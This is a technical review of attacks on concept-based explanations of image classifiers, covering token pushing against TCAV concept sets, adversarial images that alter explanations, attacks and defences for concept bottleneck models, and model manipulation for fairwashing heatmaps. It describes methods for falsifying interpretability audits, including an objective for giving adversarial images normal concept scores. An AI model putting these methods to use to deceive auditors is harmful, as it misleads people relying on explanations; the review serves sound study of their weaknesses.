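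Captum's formula seems more likely. Every score in the table lies between 0 and 1, whereas an average sensitivity could be any size because it depends on the scale of the layer's activations. Captum also returns a score for the random pictures, and in its documentation's example, the concept's score and the random pictures' score always add up to 1. If the table uses this formula, an analyst who got 0.29 for stripes would also see 0.71 for a set of random photographs.

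This makes the low scores somewhat puzzling. An attack that merely erased the concept would produce a CAV with a random direction and scores scattered around 0.5. Brown and Kvinge's attacked scores run from 0.17 to 0.44 and vary little between the 70 sets of non-concept examples, so the altered pictures must yield a CAV that consistently points away from "zebra". A significance test would not reject such a result, so the analyst would see a reliable negative finding.

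### How much of the effect is noise

The Gaussian noise results may explain this. The attack on mixed3b lowered the score by 0.51, and noise alone accounts for 0.28 of that, or more than half. Noise accounts for a fifth of the drop at mixed3a and almost none of it at the two later layers.

Random noise should hardly move the activations in any particular direction, so a drop from 0.90 to 0.62 needs an explanation. The noise makes all the stripe pictures grainy but none of the random photographs, so the classifier may be separating the two sets partly by graininess. The CAV would then point partly towards "grainy", which has nothing to do with zebras. Token pushing may work partly in the same way, since it also leaves a fine pattern on every concept example and on no non-concept example.

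Adding the same noise to the non-concept examples would be a simple control, because graininess would then no longer distinguish the two sets. Brown and Kvinge do not report such a test. They also do not state how strong the noise was, so readers cannot tell whether the noise and the attack changed the pixels by similar amounts.

The table does at least show that the attacks lower the score more than noise of the strength tested. The noisy pictures scored above 0.6 at all four layers, while every attack brought the score below 0.45. At mixed3b, for example, the score was 0.37 under the attack on the logit and 0.62 with noise.

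### Other concepts and classes

The attack also lowered the score of "scaly" for all four kinds of snake, although Brown and Kvinge note that its success depended on the class, the concept and the layer. For green snakes, the score fell only slightly at mixed3b but much further at mixed4a.

They then repeated the test on a second network, a ResNet-18 trained to recognise species in the bird photographs of Caltech-UCSD Birds 200. The four concepts, taken from the dataset's labels, were three bill shapes ("all-purpose", "needle" and "spatulate") and red as the main colour. They paired each concept with 70 species, for a total of 280 pairs. The published graph shows substantial changes in the scores, but it covers only Brewer's blackbird with three concepts.

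The study is larger than its graphs suggest, but readers can't tell how often the attack failed. Many of the 280 pairs must also have been poor tests of an attack meant to hide a concept, because a needle-shaped bill can't matter much for recognising most species. The success rate among pairs with a high score before the attack would be better evidence of how well it works than the single blackbird example.

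Brown and Kvinge also attacked relative TCAV, which replaces the random photographs with pictures of a second concept. The score indicates which of the two concepts matters more to the class. With unaltered pictures, stripes were more important for zebras than dots or zigzags. After an untargeted attack on the stripes, dots scored far ahead of stripes at all three layers tested, mixed4c, mixed4d and mixed4e. Zigzags were clearly ahead at mixed4c and slightly ahead at the other two. The attack altered only the pictures of stripes, and pushed them towards the average random photograph rather than towards dots or zigzags. This was enough to reverse the ranking of the concepts, which analysts often care about more than any single score.

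### Making corgis look important for honeycombs

The targeted experiments start from concepts that should be unrelated to the class. Brown and Kvinge took images of Pembroke Welsh corgis and dumbbells from ImageNet and of a bubbly texture from the texture collection. They pushed all three sets towards the centroid of the "honeycombed" texture, then computed scores for the class "honeycomb". All three concepts scored higher than before at each of the six plotted layers, from mixed3a to mixed4d.

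This result, which gives the paper its title, is convincing but limited. The tests with corgis and dumbbells are better evidence than the one with the bubbly texture, which presumably already looks a little like a honeycomb. But all three tests use the same class and target concept, and Brown and Kvinge give the scores only as a graph.

The experiment also tests less than Brown and Kvinge's definition of a targeted attack, which requires the attacked concept to resemble the target for any input. Under that definition, the concept built from altered corgi images should score about the same as "honeycombed" for every class, including honeycombs, beehives and wire fences. Brown and Kvinge only check whether the scores for honeycombs rise. That is enough for an attacker who wants to discredit one finding, but it doesn't show how closely the attacked concept imitates its target.

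Their abstract gives a different example, in which polka dots become important for classifying zebras, but that combination is not in their list of targeted experiments. A different research group later ran it for *GCAV*, pushing dots towards stripes at one layer, which raised the sign-count score from 0.52 to 0.96. This independently confirms the targeted attack and removes the doubt about the formula, because 0.5 is the neutral value of a sign-count score. The model was again GoogLeNet, so the result does not show that the attack works on other kinds of network.

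*ICON decomposition* (2026), which proposes another way to detect the concepts a network relies on, lists instability under adversarial perturbation among the known weaknesses of CAV-based scores. It cites earlier studies for this, as well as evidence that the scores shift with small changes to the concept examples or a different auditing dataset.

### Why a shared concept set is worth attacking

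Brown and Kvinge call the concept examples a single point of failure because altering a shared set affects every score computed from it. For example, the same 40 stripe pictures can be used to score all 1,000 ImageNet classes at any layer.

The value of the attack depends on whether one altered set misleads analysts whose networks the attacker has never seen. Brown and Kvinge tested this by giving stripe pictures altered using InceptionV1 to two other networks trained on ImageNet: MobileNetV2, a compact network designed for phones, and a Vision Transformer, which divides a picture into patches and processes them as a sequence. In MobileNetV2 they examined the three layers at which the sign-count score had found stripes relevant to zebras. In the Vision Transformer they examined blocks 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, which are roughly equivalent to layers.

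The magnitude scores fell significantly everywhere except at block 4 of the Vision Transformer. According to the graph's caption, all the blocks were insensitive to stripes after the attack, which doesn't fit the exception in the text. The drop is notable because a transformer works quite differently from InceptionV1. Brown and Kvinge describe the transfer between architectures as "moderate", which seems fair.

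All of these tests give the attacker an important advantage because the three networks learned from the same photographs and may therefore have learned similar features. An attacker who alters a public set of stripe images doesn't know whether the next user will examine an ImageNet classifier or a model trained on medical scans. Brown and Kvinge did not test transfer to networks trained on different data.

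If graininess does explain part of the effect, however, the attack may transfer to other networks more easily than it seems. An attacker would not need to predict another network's internal workings in detail, because any network that registers fine texture could separate the altered pictures from the unaltered ones. Measuring how well the noisy pictures transfer to MobileNetV2 and the Vision Transformer would help settle this.

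The attacker also needs to be able to change the concept examples. Brown and Kvinge assume that the attacker can read and change them "either before or after they have been collected". An attacker who changes them afterwards must gain access to where the set is stored or be the person who maintains it. An attacker could change them beforehand by posting altered pictures of stripes online and waiting for somebody to collect them.

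The second route is harder than it may seem from the experiments, which altered every concept picture in the set. With a difference of means, altering a share $q$ of the pictures produces only $q$ times the shift, so an attacker who gets 10 altered pictures into a set of 40 moves the mean a quarter as far. This might still be enough for a concept whose sensitivities are close to zero, but probably not for one that the network relies on heavily. People who assemble collections also tend to resize and compress the pictures, which can damage finely tuned pixel changes. Brown and Kvinge do not report whether their changes would survive this.

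### Pictures made from the concept vector

A score is only one use of a CAV. Brown and Kvinge also attacked faceted feature visualisation, a method that Goh and colleagues introduced in 2021 to show what a single neuron in a network responds to. Ordinary feature visualisation starts from random noise and changes it step by step into a picture that strongly activates the neuron. Some neurons respond to several unrelated things, such as boats and cats' legs, and the picture then becomes a confusing mixture. The faceted version uses a CAV to steer the picture towards one concept. For neuron $i$, it looks for the picture $x$ that maximises

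$$f_{\ell,i}(x)+v_C\cdot\big(f_\ell(x)\odot\nabla f_{\ell,i}(x)\big),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The first term rewards activating the neuron. The second rewards activations that lie along the CAV, weighted by how much each one affects the neuron.

Because this method trains its CAV the same way TCAV does, the attack needed no modification. For one neuron in mixed4d, the steered pictures showed recognisable stripes or dots when the concept examples were clean, but neither when the examples were attacked.

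To measure the change across many neurons, Brown and Kvinge produced pictures for every channel in four layers of InceptionV1 and compared them using a variant of the Fréchet Inception distance. This distance compares the statistics of the activations that two collections of pictures produce in another network, so similar collections have a distance near 0. Two clean runs with different concept and non-concept examples were 0.26 apart. The pictures made after an attack on mixed3b were 1.39 from one clean run and 1.34 from the other.

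The experiment shows that faceted feature visualisation is fragile, but it is weak evidence that token pushing in particular breaks it. Pictures made from noisy concept examples were also 1.21 and 1.14 from the clean runs, and only 0.36 from the attacked pictures. So most of the measured change occurs without any adversary, and the attacked pictures resemble the noisy ones almost as closely as two clean runs resemble each other.

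The same comparison also suggests that the edits add something to the CAV as well as removing the concept. Pictures made with no concept were at distances of 1.08 and 0.96 from the clean runs. Both noise and the attack moved the pictures further away than that, which is consistent with the CAV having picked up a texture of its own.

Kim and colleagues suggested using DeepDream to check that a CAV represents its concept. DeepDream alters a picture until its activations line up with a chosen direction, so a CAV for stripes should produce stripes. To test whether this check would catch token pushing, Brown and Kvinge attacked the pictures of stripes, honeycombed textures and scales, targeting layer mixed4d, and made DeepDream pictures from the resulting CAVs at layers mixed3b and mixed4b.

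The pictures from the attacked CAVs still looked like the original concepts, apart from unnatural colours. For stripes, an untargeted attack on the same layer lowered the score from 0.90 to 0.30 at mixed3b and from 0.68 to 0.18 at mixed4b (see the table above). An auditor could therefore see stripes in the picture and conclude that the CAV was sound, even though the score was badly wrong.

This may be because DeepDream shows whatever dominates the CAV, while the score depends on the CAV's component along the class gradient, which may be small. In the two-dimensional example, turning the CAV by 13.5 degrees halved the sign-count score, but the turned vector still had a cosine of 0.97 with the original, so a picture made from it would look much the same. Faceted feature visualisation is more affected by such a turn because its second term multiplies the CAV by a gradient, much as the sensitivity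 calculation does. This may be why the concept disappeared from those pictures but not from the DeepDream ones.

Brown and Kvinge conclude that DeepDream is not an effective defence. Their test was small, with three concepts, two layers and a comparison by eye, but one clear failure is enough to show that a convincing picture doesn't prove a CAV is sound. The strange colours might still warn an auditor, but Brown and Kvinge could recognise them as strange because they also had the clean pictures. An auditor who receives only the altered set would have to know what colours to expect.

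## Experiments that alter the images being explained

An altered class image, unlike an altered concept set, changes only one sensitivity. With the model and the CAV fixed, each class image has one vote in the sign-count score, so an attacker who alters $m$ of $n$ class images can move the score by at most

$$|\text{new score}-\text{old score}|\le\frac{m}{n}.$$

If 80 of 100 zebra pictures have a positive sensitivity to stripes, altering ten of them can move the score from 0.80 to anywhere between 0.70 and 0.90. To lower it to the neutral 0.50, an attacker has to alter 30 of the 80 positive pictures. An outsider who can only add pictures, perhaps by submitting them to a service whose traffic the auditor samples, has slightly less influence. Ten added pictures put the score between 80/110, or 0.73, and 90/110, or 0.82. Repeating the analysis with new non-concept examples doesn't loosen the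 limit, because it holds for each run's CAV and therefore for the average of the runs.

The magnitude score has no such limit. If 100 class images each have a sensitivity of 0.05, changing one of them to −10 moves the average from 0.05 to −0.05. Captum's formula gives a number between 0 and 1, but one image can still dominate it. If 100 images each have a sensitivity of 0.01, the result is 1, and changing one of them to −1 lowers it to 0.50. In both cases, the change in the score depends on how large a gradient the attacker can produce in a single image.

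Averaging therefore protects the sign-count score from outsiders who control a few images, but not from a developer who supplies all the class images, since $m$ then equals $n$. It also doesn't protect explanations of single images, where $n$ is 1.

The attacker also has to be able to change the sensitivity in the first place. Adding a pixel change $\delta$ to a class image $x$ changes its sensitivity by

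$$S_C(x+\delta)-S_C(x)=\Big[\nabla h_{\ell,k}\big(f_\ell(x+\delta)\big)-\nabla h_{\ell,k}\big(f_\ell(x)\big)\Big]\cdot v_C .$$

To affect the score, an altered class image must change the gradient as well as the activations. If everything after the chosen layer is linear, the gradient is the same for every image, so altering class images cannot affect the score. An auditor could exploit this by analysing the last layer before a linear output, but the sign-count score would then be a crude 0 or 1.

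### Images that fool the classifier

Adversarial images contain small changes that make a classifier choose the wrong class. They matter for concept scores when the auditor selects class images using the model's predictions, because an image that the model misclassifies as a zebra is then included in the zebra set.

Kim and colleagues tested adversarial images in the appendix to their TCAV paper. They used the fast gradient sign method, which computes the gradient once and shifts every pixel value by the same small amount in whichever direction favours the wrong class. One set of images started from random noise and the other from photographs of things other than zebras, which were changed imperceptibly. The network classified the noise as a zebra with 100% confidence and the photographs with 99% confidence. In both sets, however, the distribution of scores for "striped" differed from that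 for ordinary zebra pictures.

Making a network answer "zebra" therefore doesn't automatically give the picture a zebra's explanation. The test covers one class and one simple attack, and Kim and colleagues present the result only as a graph. Their attack also aimed only at the prediction. An attacker who wanted the scores to look normal too would have optimised for both. (Adversarial images also feature in tests of A-CAV and concept activation regions, two concept representations designed to be more stable, which come up later.)

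In *The Anatomy of Adversarial Attacks* (2024), Mikriukov, Schwalbe and colleagues conducted a larger study of what happens inside the network. They took 50 pictures from each of eight ImageNet classes, including fire trucks, taxis and zebras, and used three gradient-based methods to make five networks misclassify pictures from each class as each of the other seven. This produced 42,000 altered pictures. They also tested adversarial patches, which visibly change one small region instead of slightly changing the whole picture.

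The three gradient-based methods differ in strength. Projected gradient descent and the closely related basic iterative method (BIM) keep pixel changes within a fixed limit, while the Carlini-Wagner attack looks for the smallest change that succeeds. Under all three, the activations of the altered images moved further from those of the originals with each layer. In the last layers of ResNet50 and MobileNet, the cosine similarity between original and altered activations was close to 0.2 under projected gradient descent and BIM.

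Mikriukov and colleagues split the activations at a deep layer into a few recurring patterns and treated each pattern as a concept, instead of starting from concepts that a user had named. A person can then try to name each pattern from example pictures. In ResNet18, one pattern in pictures of fire trucks corresponded to the bottom of the cabin. Its importance weight was −7.61 in the clean pictures, −24.97 after BIM had altered them so that the model classified the fire trucks as taxis, and −27.45 after the Carlini-Wagner attack. BIM also produced a new pattern that the researchers couldn't interpret.

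The order of importance also changed. Mikriukov and colleagues report that the cabin pattern fell from first place to third after both attacks. Its rank after the Carlini-Wagner attack is doubtful, because they number the patterns by rank and give this one the number for first place. The patterns' ranks before and after that attack had a correlation of only 0.6, which is more reliable evidence of reordering. Their weights had a correlation of 0.76.

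These changes are larger than an attack on a few class images could cause in an ordinary TCAV analysis. Mikriukov and colleagues altered every image and extracted the patterns again from the altered images, so the concept directions changed too. With a fixed CAV, only the gradients at the altered images would change. Still, the study shows that someone who analyses a set of adversarial images may get a quite different account of what matters to the network, even if the attacker did not try to falsify the explanation.

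### Images that change only the explanation

A changed prediction can give an attack away. A more careful attacker would keep the model's output the same and change only the explanation, which is possible because the output and its gradient can behave very differently. Suppose that the output depends on a single activation $a$ through

$$h(a)=5+0.01\sin(1000a).$$

At $a=0$ the output is 5 and its slope is 10. At $a=\pi/1000$, or about 0.003, the output is again 5 but the slope is −10. The output stays within 0.01 of 5 between these points, yet an explanation based on the slope reverses. Real networks can have similar ripples, and an attacker who finds them can reverse an explanation while barely changing the output.

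In *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022) ran such an attack on VGG16, an older image classifier. The explanations were heatmaps from layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards through the layers to divide the output among the pixels. Using a procedure from earlier work, they altered 50 pictures of Tibetan terriers so that each heatmap would resemble that of a random picture from another class. The alterations had to leave each picture looking the same, with about the same output and a similar total relevance in its heatmap.

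The attack succeeded in making the heatmaps closer on average to the attacker's targets than to the original heatmaps. It did not target TCAV scores, but it is relevant to them because the heatmaps, like TCAV's sensitivity, depend on how the output responds to the activations.

Chormai and colleagues then looked for the part of the explanation that the attack had changed least. Their method, principal relevant component analysis, finds the direction in a layer that contributes most to a class on average. For a direction $u$ of length 1, the contribution is

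$$R_u=(u\cdot a)(u\cdot c),$$

where $a$ is the list of activations and $c$ describes how the output responds to them. The first factor measures how strongly the direction is present in the picture. In the simplest version of the method, $c$ is the gradient, and the second factor is then exactly the sensitivity to $u$. The terrier experiment used a more elaborate $c$ from relevance propagation.

They computed this direction from 500 unaltered training images of terriers and used it to split each manipulated heatmap into two parts. The part along this direction was closer to the original heatmap than to the target, while the rest contained features of both. When they included further directions, the first part came to resemble the target too.

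This suggests that the explanation is harder to falsify along the direction a class relies on most. The geometry of the CAV also supports this. However, the experiment covers one class at one layer of one network. The attack also targeted the whole heatmap, and the main direction might have been less robust if the attacker had targeted it specifically.

Earlier work that Chormai and colleagues discuss relates how large the manipulation can be to curvature, which is how quickly the gradient changes from point to point. In the sine example, curvature lets the slope reverse over such a short distance. Many networks use ReLU, a function with a sharp corner at zero, and replacing it with a rounded version called softplus makes explanations harder to manipulate. An auditor can do this without retraining the model, but the explanation then describes a slightly different function from the one in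 use.

### Concept scores as an alarm

If adversarial images have unusual concept scores, a defender could use the scores to detect them. Kim and colleagues suggest a dictionary that records, for each class, the usual distribution of scores for many concepts. If a suspicious set of images classified as zebras had scores far from those recorded for zebras, the system would raise an alert. Kim and colleagues add that this may not be enough for a defence. A single picture and a single CAV give a sign-count score of either 0 or 1, so the comparison needs several pictures or several CAVs.

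Chang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *What's Pulling the Strings?*, built a detector, ConceptLens, on a related idea. It uses ALBEF, a publicly available model trained on images and text, to check whether a picture fits the class assigned by the classifier under attack, rather than using concept scores from that classifier. If the classifier labels an altered picture of an airplane as a bird, ConceptLens compares the picture with a sentence describing it as a picture of a bird. It measures how similar the picture and the sentence are and what probability ALBEF assigns to the word "bird" when that word is hidden. It also identifies which parts of the picture ALBEF connects with the word.

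The detector learns the normal range of these measurements from clean pictures only. For a new picture with measurements $z$, it computes the distance

$$D(z)=\sqrt{(z-\mu)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)},$$

where $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the clean measurements. The covariance makes a deviation count for more if clean pictures rarely vary in that direction. ConceptLens flags pictures whose distance is too large.

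Chang and colleagues tested it on CIFAR-10 with 500 successful attacks of each kind. The table gives the share of attacks it detected, along with results for a version using BLIP (another image-text model) and for DNN-GP, an earlier detector that requires training on the classifier's full dataset.

| Attack | ConceptLens with ALBEF | ConceptLens with BLIP | DNN-GP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast gradient sign method, limit 8/255 | 100% | 99.5% | 100% |
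| Change to three pixels | 90% | 100% | 92.5% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 66% | 99.5% | 100% |
| DeepFool | 52.5% | 99.5% | 99.8% |

The ALBEF version is weak against Carlini-Wagner and DeepFool, two attacks designed to make very small changes. Chang and colleagues conclude that small changes are harder to detect, but the BLIP results show that this depends heavily on the image-text model. BLIP needs more computing power than ALBEF.

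The false positive rate, presumably the share of clean pictures that the detector flags, was at most 1.5% for both versions in these tests. Most alerts could still be false, because attacks may be rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 pictures carry a Carlini-Wagner attack. The ALBEF version would catch 66 of them, but at a 1.5% false positive rate it would also flag about 1,500 clean pictures, so only about 4% of its alerts would be correct.

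In all these tests, the attackers were trying to fool the classifier, not the detector. In an appendix, Chang and colleagues argue that adaptive attacks would be unlikely to succeed or too demanding to carry out, but they did not run any. They accept that an attacker with full knowledge could build a copy of ConceptLens and optimise an image against both systems at once, though with more effort. Most of that copy is already available because ALBEF is public. They also argue that an attacker limited to querying the detector would struggle because its boundary is not smooth. This is unconvincing because the boundary is an ellipsoid, which is smooth, although the image-text model could still make it irregular when traced back to the pixels. The missing experiment matters because, as Mikriukov and colleagues note, many defences against adversarial images have remained vulnerable to adaptive attacks.

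An alarm based on TCAV scores is also vulnerable to tampering with the scores themselves, for example by token pushing. If an attacker swapped in altered pictures of stripes after the defender had recorded the usual scores, ordinary zebras would set off the alarm, and the defender might raise the threshold or switch the alarm off. If the altered pictures were there from the start, the dictionary would list a low stripe score as normal, and an adversarial image with a low score would no longer stand out.

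The attacker could also leave the concept set alone and give the adversarial image normal sensitivities. Let $L$ be the usual loss that pushes the picture towards "zebra", $\bar S_j$ the typical sensitivity of real zebras to concept $j$, and $\beta$ the weight of the second goal. The attacker would then minimise

$$L(x+\delta)+\beta\sum_j\big(S_j(x+\delta)-\bar S_j\big)^2 .$$

A dictionary of 50 concepts adds 50 conditions, but the attacker can adjust many thousands of pixel values, so in theory a longer dictionary only slows the attacker down. The limit on pixel changes might still make some combinations impossible, which Kim and colleagues did not test. ConceptLens avoids tampered concept sets because it doesn't use a CAV, but for the same reason its results aren't evidence that TCAV scores would work well for detecting manipulated images.

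### Attacks on concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model has two parts. The first, $g$, predicts which named concepts, such as "black wing" or "long beak", are present in an image $x$. The second, $f$, chooses the class from those predictions alone, so the whole model is $f(g(x))$. The user reads the concept predictions as the reasons for the decision.

In *Understanding and Enhancing Robustness of Concept-based Models*, Sinha, Huai and colleagues (2022) attack the concept predictions, which they call "importance scores". But $g_j(x)$ is the model's prediction of whether concept $j$ is present in the picture, and the concept's importance depends on $f$. If $f$ is linear, concept $j$ adds $w_{kj}\,g_j(x)$ to the output for class $k$, and altering the picture can change $g_j(x)$ but not the weight $w_{kj}$. The attack can therefore make the model predict a black wing that isn't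 there, without changing the effect of black wings on the decision.

The attacker alters an image's pixels within a fixed limit, aiming to change the concept predictions as much as possible while keeping the predicted class the same. Sinha and colleagues define three versions: an erasure attack removes a concept the model had detected, an introduction attack adds one it hadn't, and a confounding attack does both. In their knee X-ray example, the attacker raises the predicted amount of bone spurs without changing the predicted severity of the disease. A doctor who trusted the concept prediction might prescribe drugs or even surgery for a problem the patient doesn't have.

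Sinha and colleagues tested the attacks on three datasets: ConceptMNIST (handwritten digits with 12 concepts), Caltech-UCSD Birds (112 concepts) and knee X-rays (ten concepts). They used 500 random test pictures from each, skipping those for which the model already got the class or many of the concepts wrong. They trained the models in three ways. In sequential training, $g$ learns the concepts first and $f$ then learns the class. In joint training, both learn together. Hybrid training trains $g$ alone for the first half and then both parts. The table shows how often the erasure attack succeeded.

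| Model | Digits | Birds | Knee X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint | 67% | 66% | 62% |
| Sequential | 44% | 56% | 54% |
| Hybrid | 51% | 59% | 54% |
| Joint, with defence | 22% | 32% | 5% |
| Hybrid, with defence | 18% | 23% | 1% |

Without a defence, the attack erased around half to two thirds of the concepts. An ordinary adversarial attack that ignored the concept predictions erased at most 4% in the joint models, so the damage isn't just a side effect of perturbing the image. For the X-rays, whose concepts are measurements rather than yes-or-no labels, the attack counted as successful if it changed the value by more than 2.

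For the introduction attack, Sinha and colleagues report the number of false concepts as a percentage of the original number. It was 30% to 33% for birds. For digits it ranged from 71% in the sequential model to 114% in the joint one, but a digit has only a few concepts, so 114% may mean just two or three false ones. The models kept more than 90% of the original concepts, which makes the change harder to notice than if all of them had been replaced.

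The confounding attack had the most visible effect on birds. Sinha and colleagues found that only a fifth of the concepts listed for the joint model before or after the attack appeared in both lists (a Jaccard index of 0.20), although the model still predicted the same species.

Sinha and colleagues suggest that joint training makes concepts easier to attack because the concepts become spuriously correlated with the predicted class. The erasure results fit this explanation, but the confounding results for the X-rays don't. There, the average concept changed by 1.06 in the sequential model and only 0.57 in the joint one, so sequential training is not a dependable safeguard.

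### Training bottleneck models to resist attack

The defence in the table, robust concept learning, is a form of adversarial training. Each stage of training first alters the pictures to make the concept predictions as wrong as possible within a pixel limit. It then adjusts the model to predict the correct concepts for both the original and altered pictures. This lowered the success rate of erasure attacks on hybrid models from 51% to 18% for digits, from 59% to 23% for birds and from 54% to 1% for X-rays.

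The other attacks also became less effective, though not to the same degree. The introduction attack on birds still added 23% false concepts in the defended hybrid model, compared with 31% before the defense and 13% in the defended joint model. Under the confounding attack, the Jaccard index for birds rose from 0.25 to 0.54 in the hybrid model, which means that still only about half of the concepts on either list were on both.

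In the X-ray results, the average change under the confounding attack fell from 0.70 to 0.0019 in the hybrid model, a drop so large that it raises doubts. The model may really have become stable, or its gradients may have become too uninformative to guide a gradient-based attack. Sinha and colleagues test robust concept learning with the same kind of attack it trains against. An adaptive attack, or one that doesn't rely on gradients, would show which explanation is right.

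*When Interpretability Becomes a Liability* (2026) introduces SPECTRA, a training method aimed mainly at the step from concepts to class. It adds the following term to the training loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{stability}}=-\log\!\big(1+\|\delta_{\min}\|_2^2\big).$$

Here $\delta_{\min}$ is the smallest successful attack in concept space, presumably the smallest change to the concept values that alters the class. The loss is lower when this change has to be larger. According to the paper, once the term's weight passes a threshold, the relative size of the perturbation jumps from about 2 to more than 10 million, which makes targeted manipulation of concepts "computationally infeasible".

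An increase that large calls for caution. Suppose that each of $K$ concepts is 0 or 1 and that the model classifies these concept lists correctly. Replacing one example's list with that of an example from another class must then change the predicted class, and the change to the list has length at most $\sqrt{K}$, or about 10.6 for 112 concepts. An accurate model of this kind therefore could not have a value in the millions. Such a value would be consistent with a model whose final step hardly responds to the concepts any more, unless the relative size measures something else. The paper's theoretical guarantee also concerns expected robustness, which is an average, and an attacker can choose images with below-average protection.

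Even a real gain would address a different problem from the one Sinha and colleagues demonstrate, because their attacks change the concepts while keeping the class the same. If the class can withstand larger changes to the concepts, an attacker can falsify the concepts more without changing the class. The length of $\delta_{\min}$ also doesn't measure how far a small change to the pixels can move the concept predictions. To test SPECTRA against someone who alters images, the adaptive attack would have to start from the pixels.

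Earlier studies disagree about whether a bottleneck makes a model's decisions more or less robust than those of a standard classifier. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable but Fragile?*, attribute this partly to different measurements. Rasheed and colleagues, who found that bottlenecks helped, looked at the predicted class, while Sinha and colleagues looked at the concepts.

Zhang and colleagues compared a standard ResNet-50 with a bottleneck version of the same network, using artificial pictures from an image generator. They could alter a picture gradually by adding noise to the generator's internal code, or switch individual concepts on and off before generation. They kept only pictures that both models initially assigned to the same class.

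On bird pictures, the bottleneck model's prediction changed more often than the standard model's at every strength of both kinds of alteration. After correction for the number of comparisons, only the difference for five switched concepts remained statistically significant. On RIVAL-10, a dataset with ten easily distinguished classes, almost no alteration changed either model's prediction, so the test couldn't separate the models.

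Under deliberate attack, the bottleneck model was more robust when the attacker changed the generator's internal code and less robust when the attacker changed the concepts. Zhang and colleagues explain that a bottleneck can filter out irrelevant variation but also gives the attacker a new place to interfere. The number of concepts made no consistent difference. When they switched many concepts on RIVAL-10 with a vocabulary of 27 concepts, the bottleneck model changed its prediction slightly less often than the standard model (9.29% compared with 9.42%). With 36 concepts, it did so slightly more often (3.11% compared with 2.65%).

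Neither design was consistently better, at least for generated pictures and the type of bottleneck that Zhang and colleagues used. This type is added to an already trained network and represents each concept by a direction similar to a CAV. The model bases its predictions on those directions, so someone who tampered with the concept examples during construction might change its predictions as well as its explanations.

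## Theory and experiments on altered models

A developer who dislikes a concept score can change the model instead of the pictures. Retraining the model to ignore the concept would improve the score honestly. A dishonest developer would change the score without changing the model's reliance on the concept. Reliance here means an effect that an outsider could observe, such as a network's output changing when stripes appear in real pictures or disappear from them.

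Searches, though not exhaustive, have found no study that fine-tunes a model specifically to falsify its TCAV scores. The 2025 attack by Schnoor and colleagues changes the CAV but not the model's weights. The case that a developer could falsify the scores by altering the model is therefore indirect, based on older experiments with heatmaps and a theorem about gradients.

### Misleading heatmaps from altered networks

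In 2019, Heo, Joo and Moon, in *Fooling Neural Network Interpretations via Adversarial Model Manipulation*, showed that they could change a network's heatmaps drastically with little loss of accuracy. They fine-tuned three trained ImageNet classifiers (VGG19, ResNet50 and DenseNet121), which means they trained them a little further. Some of the altered networks' heatmaps highlighted the frame of every picture, wherever the object was. Others no longer highlighted the pixels that had originally scored highest. The changes also appeared in heatmaps for pictures that the networks had not seen in training.

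The Grad-CAM results are the most relevant to TCAV because both methods use the gradient of the class output with respect to a layer's activations. Moving the Grad-CAM heatmap to the frame succeeded, by Heo and colleagues' own threshold, for 89% of 10,000 test pictures with VGG19, 97% with ResNet50 and 82% with DenseNet121. These three networks lost between 0.7 and 1.9 percentage points of accuracy. The largest loss among the 24 altered networks whose accuracy Heo and colleagues tabulated was 3.1 points.

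Producing a specific false explanation was harder than highlighting the frame. Heo and colleagues combined photographs of elephants and fire engines and tried to swap the two classes' explanations. With relevance propagation, the swap succeeded for about 95% of 200 test pictures in VGG19, about a third in ResNet50 and none in DenseNet121. Hiding one named concept also requires a specific result, so the high success rates for highlighting the frame may overstate the risk to TCAV. But a concept score is a single number, so it should be easier to control than a whole heatmap.

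Fine-tuning that changed the heatmaps might also have changed what the networks relied on. To check this, Heo and colleagues took an altered DenseNet121 and disturbed the pixels of 10,000 pictures in order of importance. When the order came from the original network's heatmaps, the original and altered networks deteriorated at almost the same rate. When it came from the altered network's heatmaps, both deteriorated more slowly than with a random order. Apparently, the altered network still used the same parts of the picture and its new heatmaps were wrong. This is good evidence that an explanation can change while what the network relies on stays the same, though it covers only one network and one kind of alteration.

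In another example, closer to an audit, they trained a classifier to predict income from census data, and relevance propagation assigned high importance to race and sex. After they altered the classifier, the explanation gave these two features almost no importance, while the accuracy stayed essentially the same.

Adding small random changes to an altered network's weights did not undo the manipulation. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients at many noisy copies of an image, was harder to manipulate. Heo and colleagues had to give up about ten points of top-5 accuracy (the share of images whose correct class is among the network's five best guesses) to get a convincing false result from it. TCAV's averaging over class images doesn't offer the same protection, because it uses one gradient per image and an altered network can give a misleading gradient at every image.

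### Why predictions do not determine the gradient

*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev et al., 2020) explains why such alterations are possible. Fairwashing means using a model's explanations to make it look acceptable when it relies on an unacceptable feature. The argument starts from the common assumption that real data fill only a small part of the space of possible inputs. Most combinations of pixel values look like static, and real photographs lie on or near a manifold, a surface with far fewer dimensions than the space of all possible images.

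A test set shows what a network does on the surface where real pictures lie. It also determines the part of the gradient that runs along this surface, because that part describes how the output changes between one real picture and a slightly different one. The rest of the gradient points off the surface and describes how the output would change for inputs that never occur. Two networks can agree on every real picture and still differ in the part that points off the surface.

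Let $d$ be the number of dimensions of the surface and $D$ the number of input values. Anders and colleagues prove that, for any classifier $g$ with bounded gradients and any chosen false explanation $h^t$, there is another classifier $\tilde g$ that gives exactly the same outputs on the surface and satisfies

$$\frac{1}{D}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\left(\frac{\partial \tilde g(x)}{\partial x_i}-h^t_i(x)\right)^2\le\frac{d}{D}$$

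at every point $x$ of the data, once the gradients and the false explanation have a suitable common scale. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values. If such pictures varied in only 30 independent ways (an invented figure), the average squared difference from the false explanation would be at most 1%.

They illustrate the idea with an imaginary bank that discriminates against women. Its model gives gender a weight of 0.9 and income a weight of 0.1, so anyone who looks at the gradient can see the problem. The bank then adds the applicant's taxes as a third input. Everyone pays 40% tax, so

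$$0.4\times\text{income}-\text{taxes}=0$$

for every real applicant. The bank can add 1,000 times this expression to the model's calculation without changing a single decision. The gradient, however, changes from $(0.9,\,0.1,\,0)$ to $(0.9,\,400.1,\,-1000)$. Gender now looks trivial beside the two financial inputs, although the bank treats women exactly as before.

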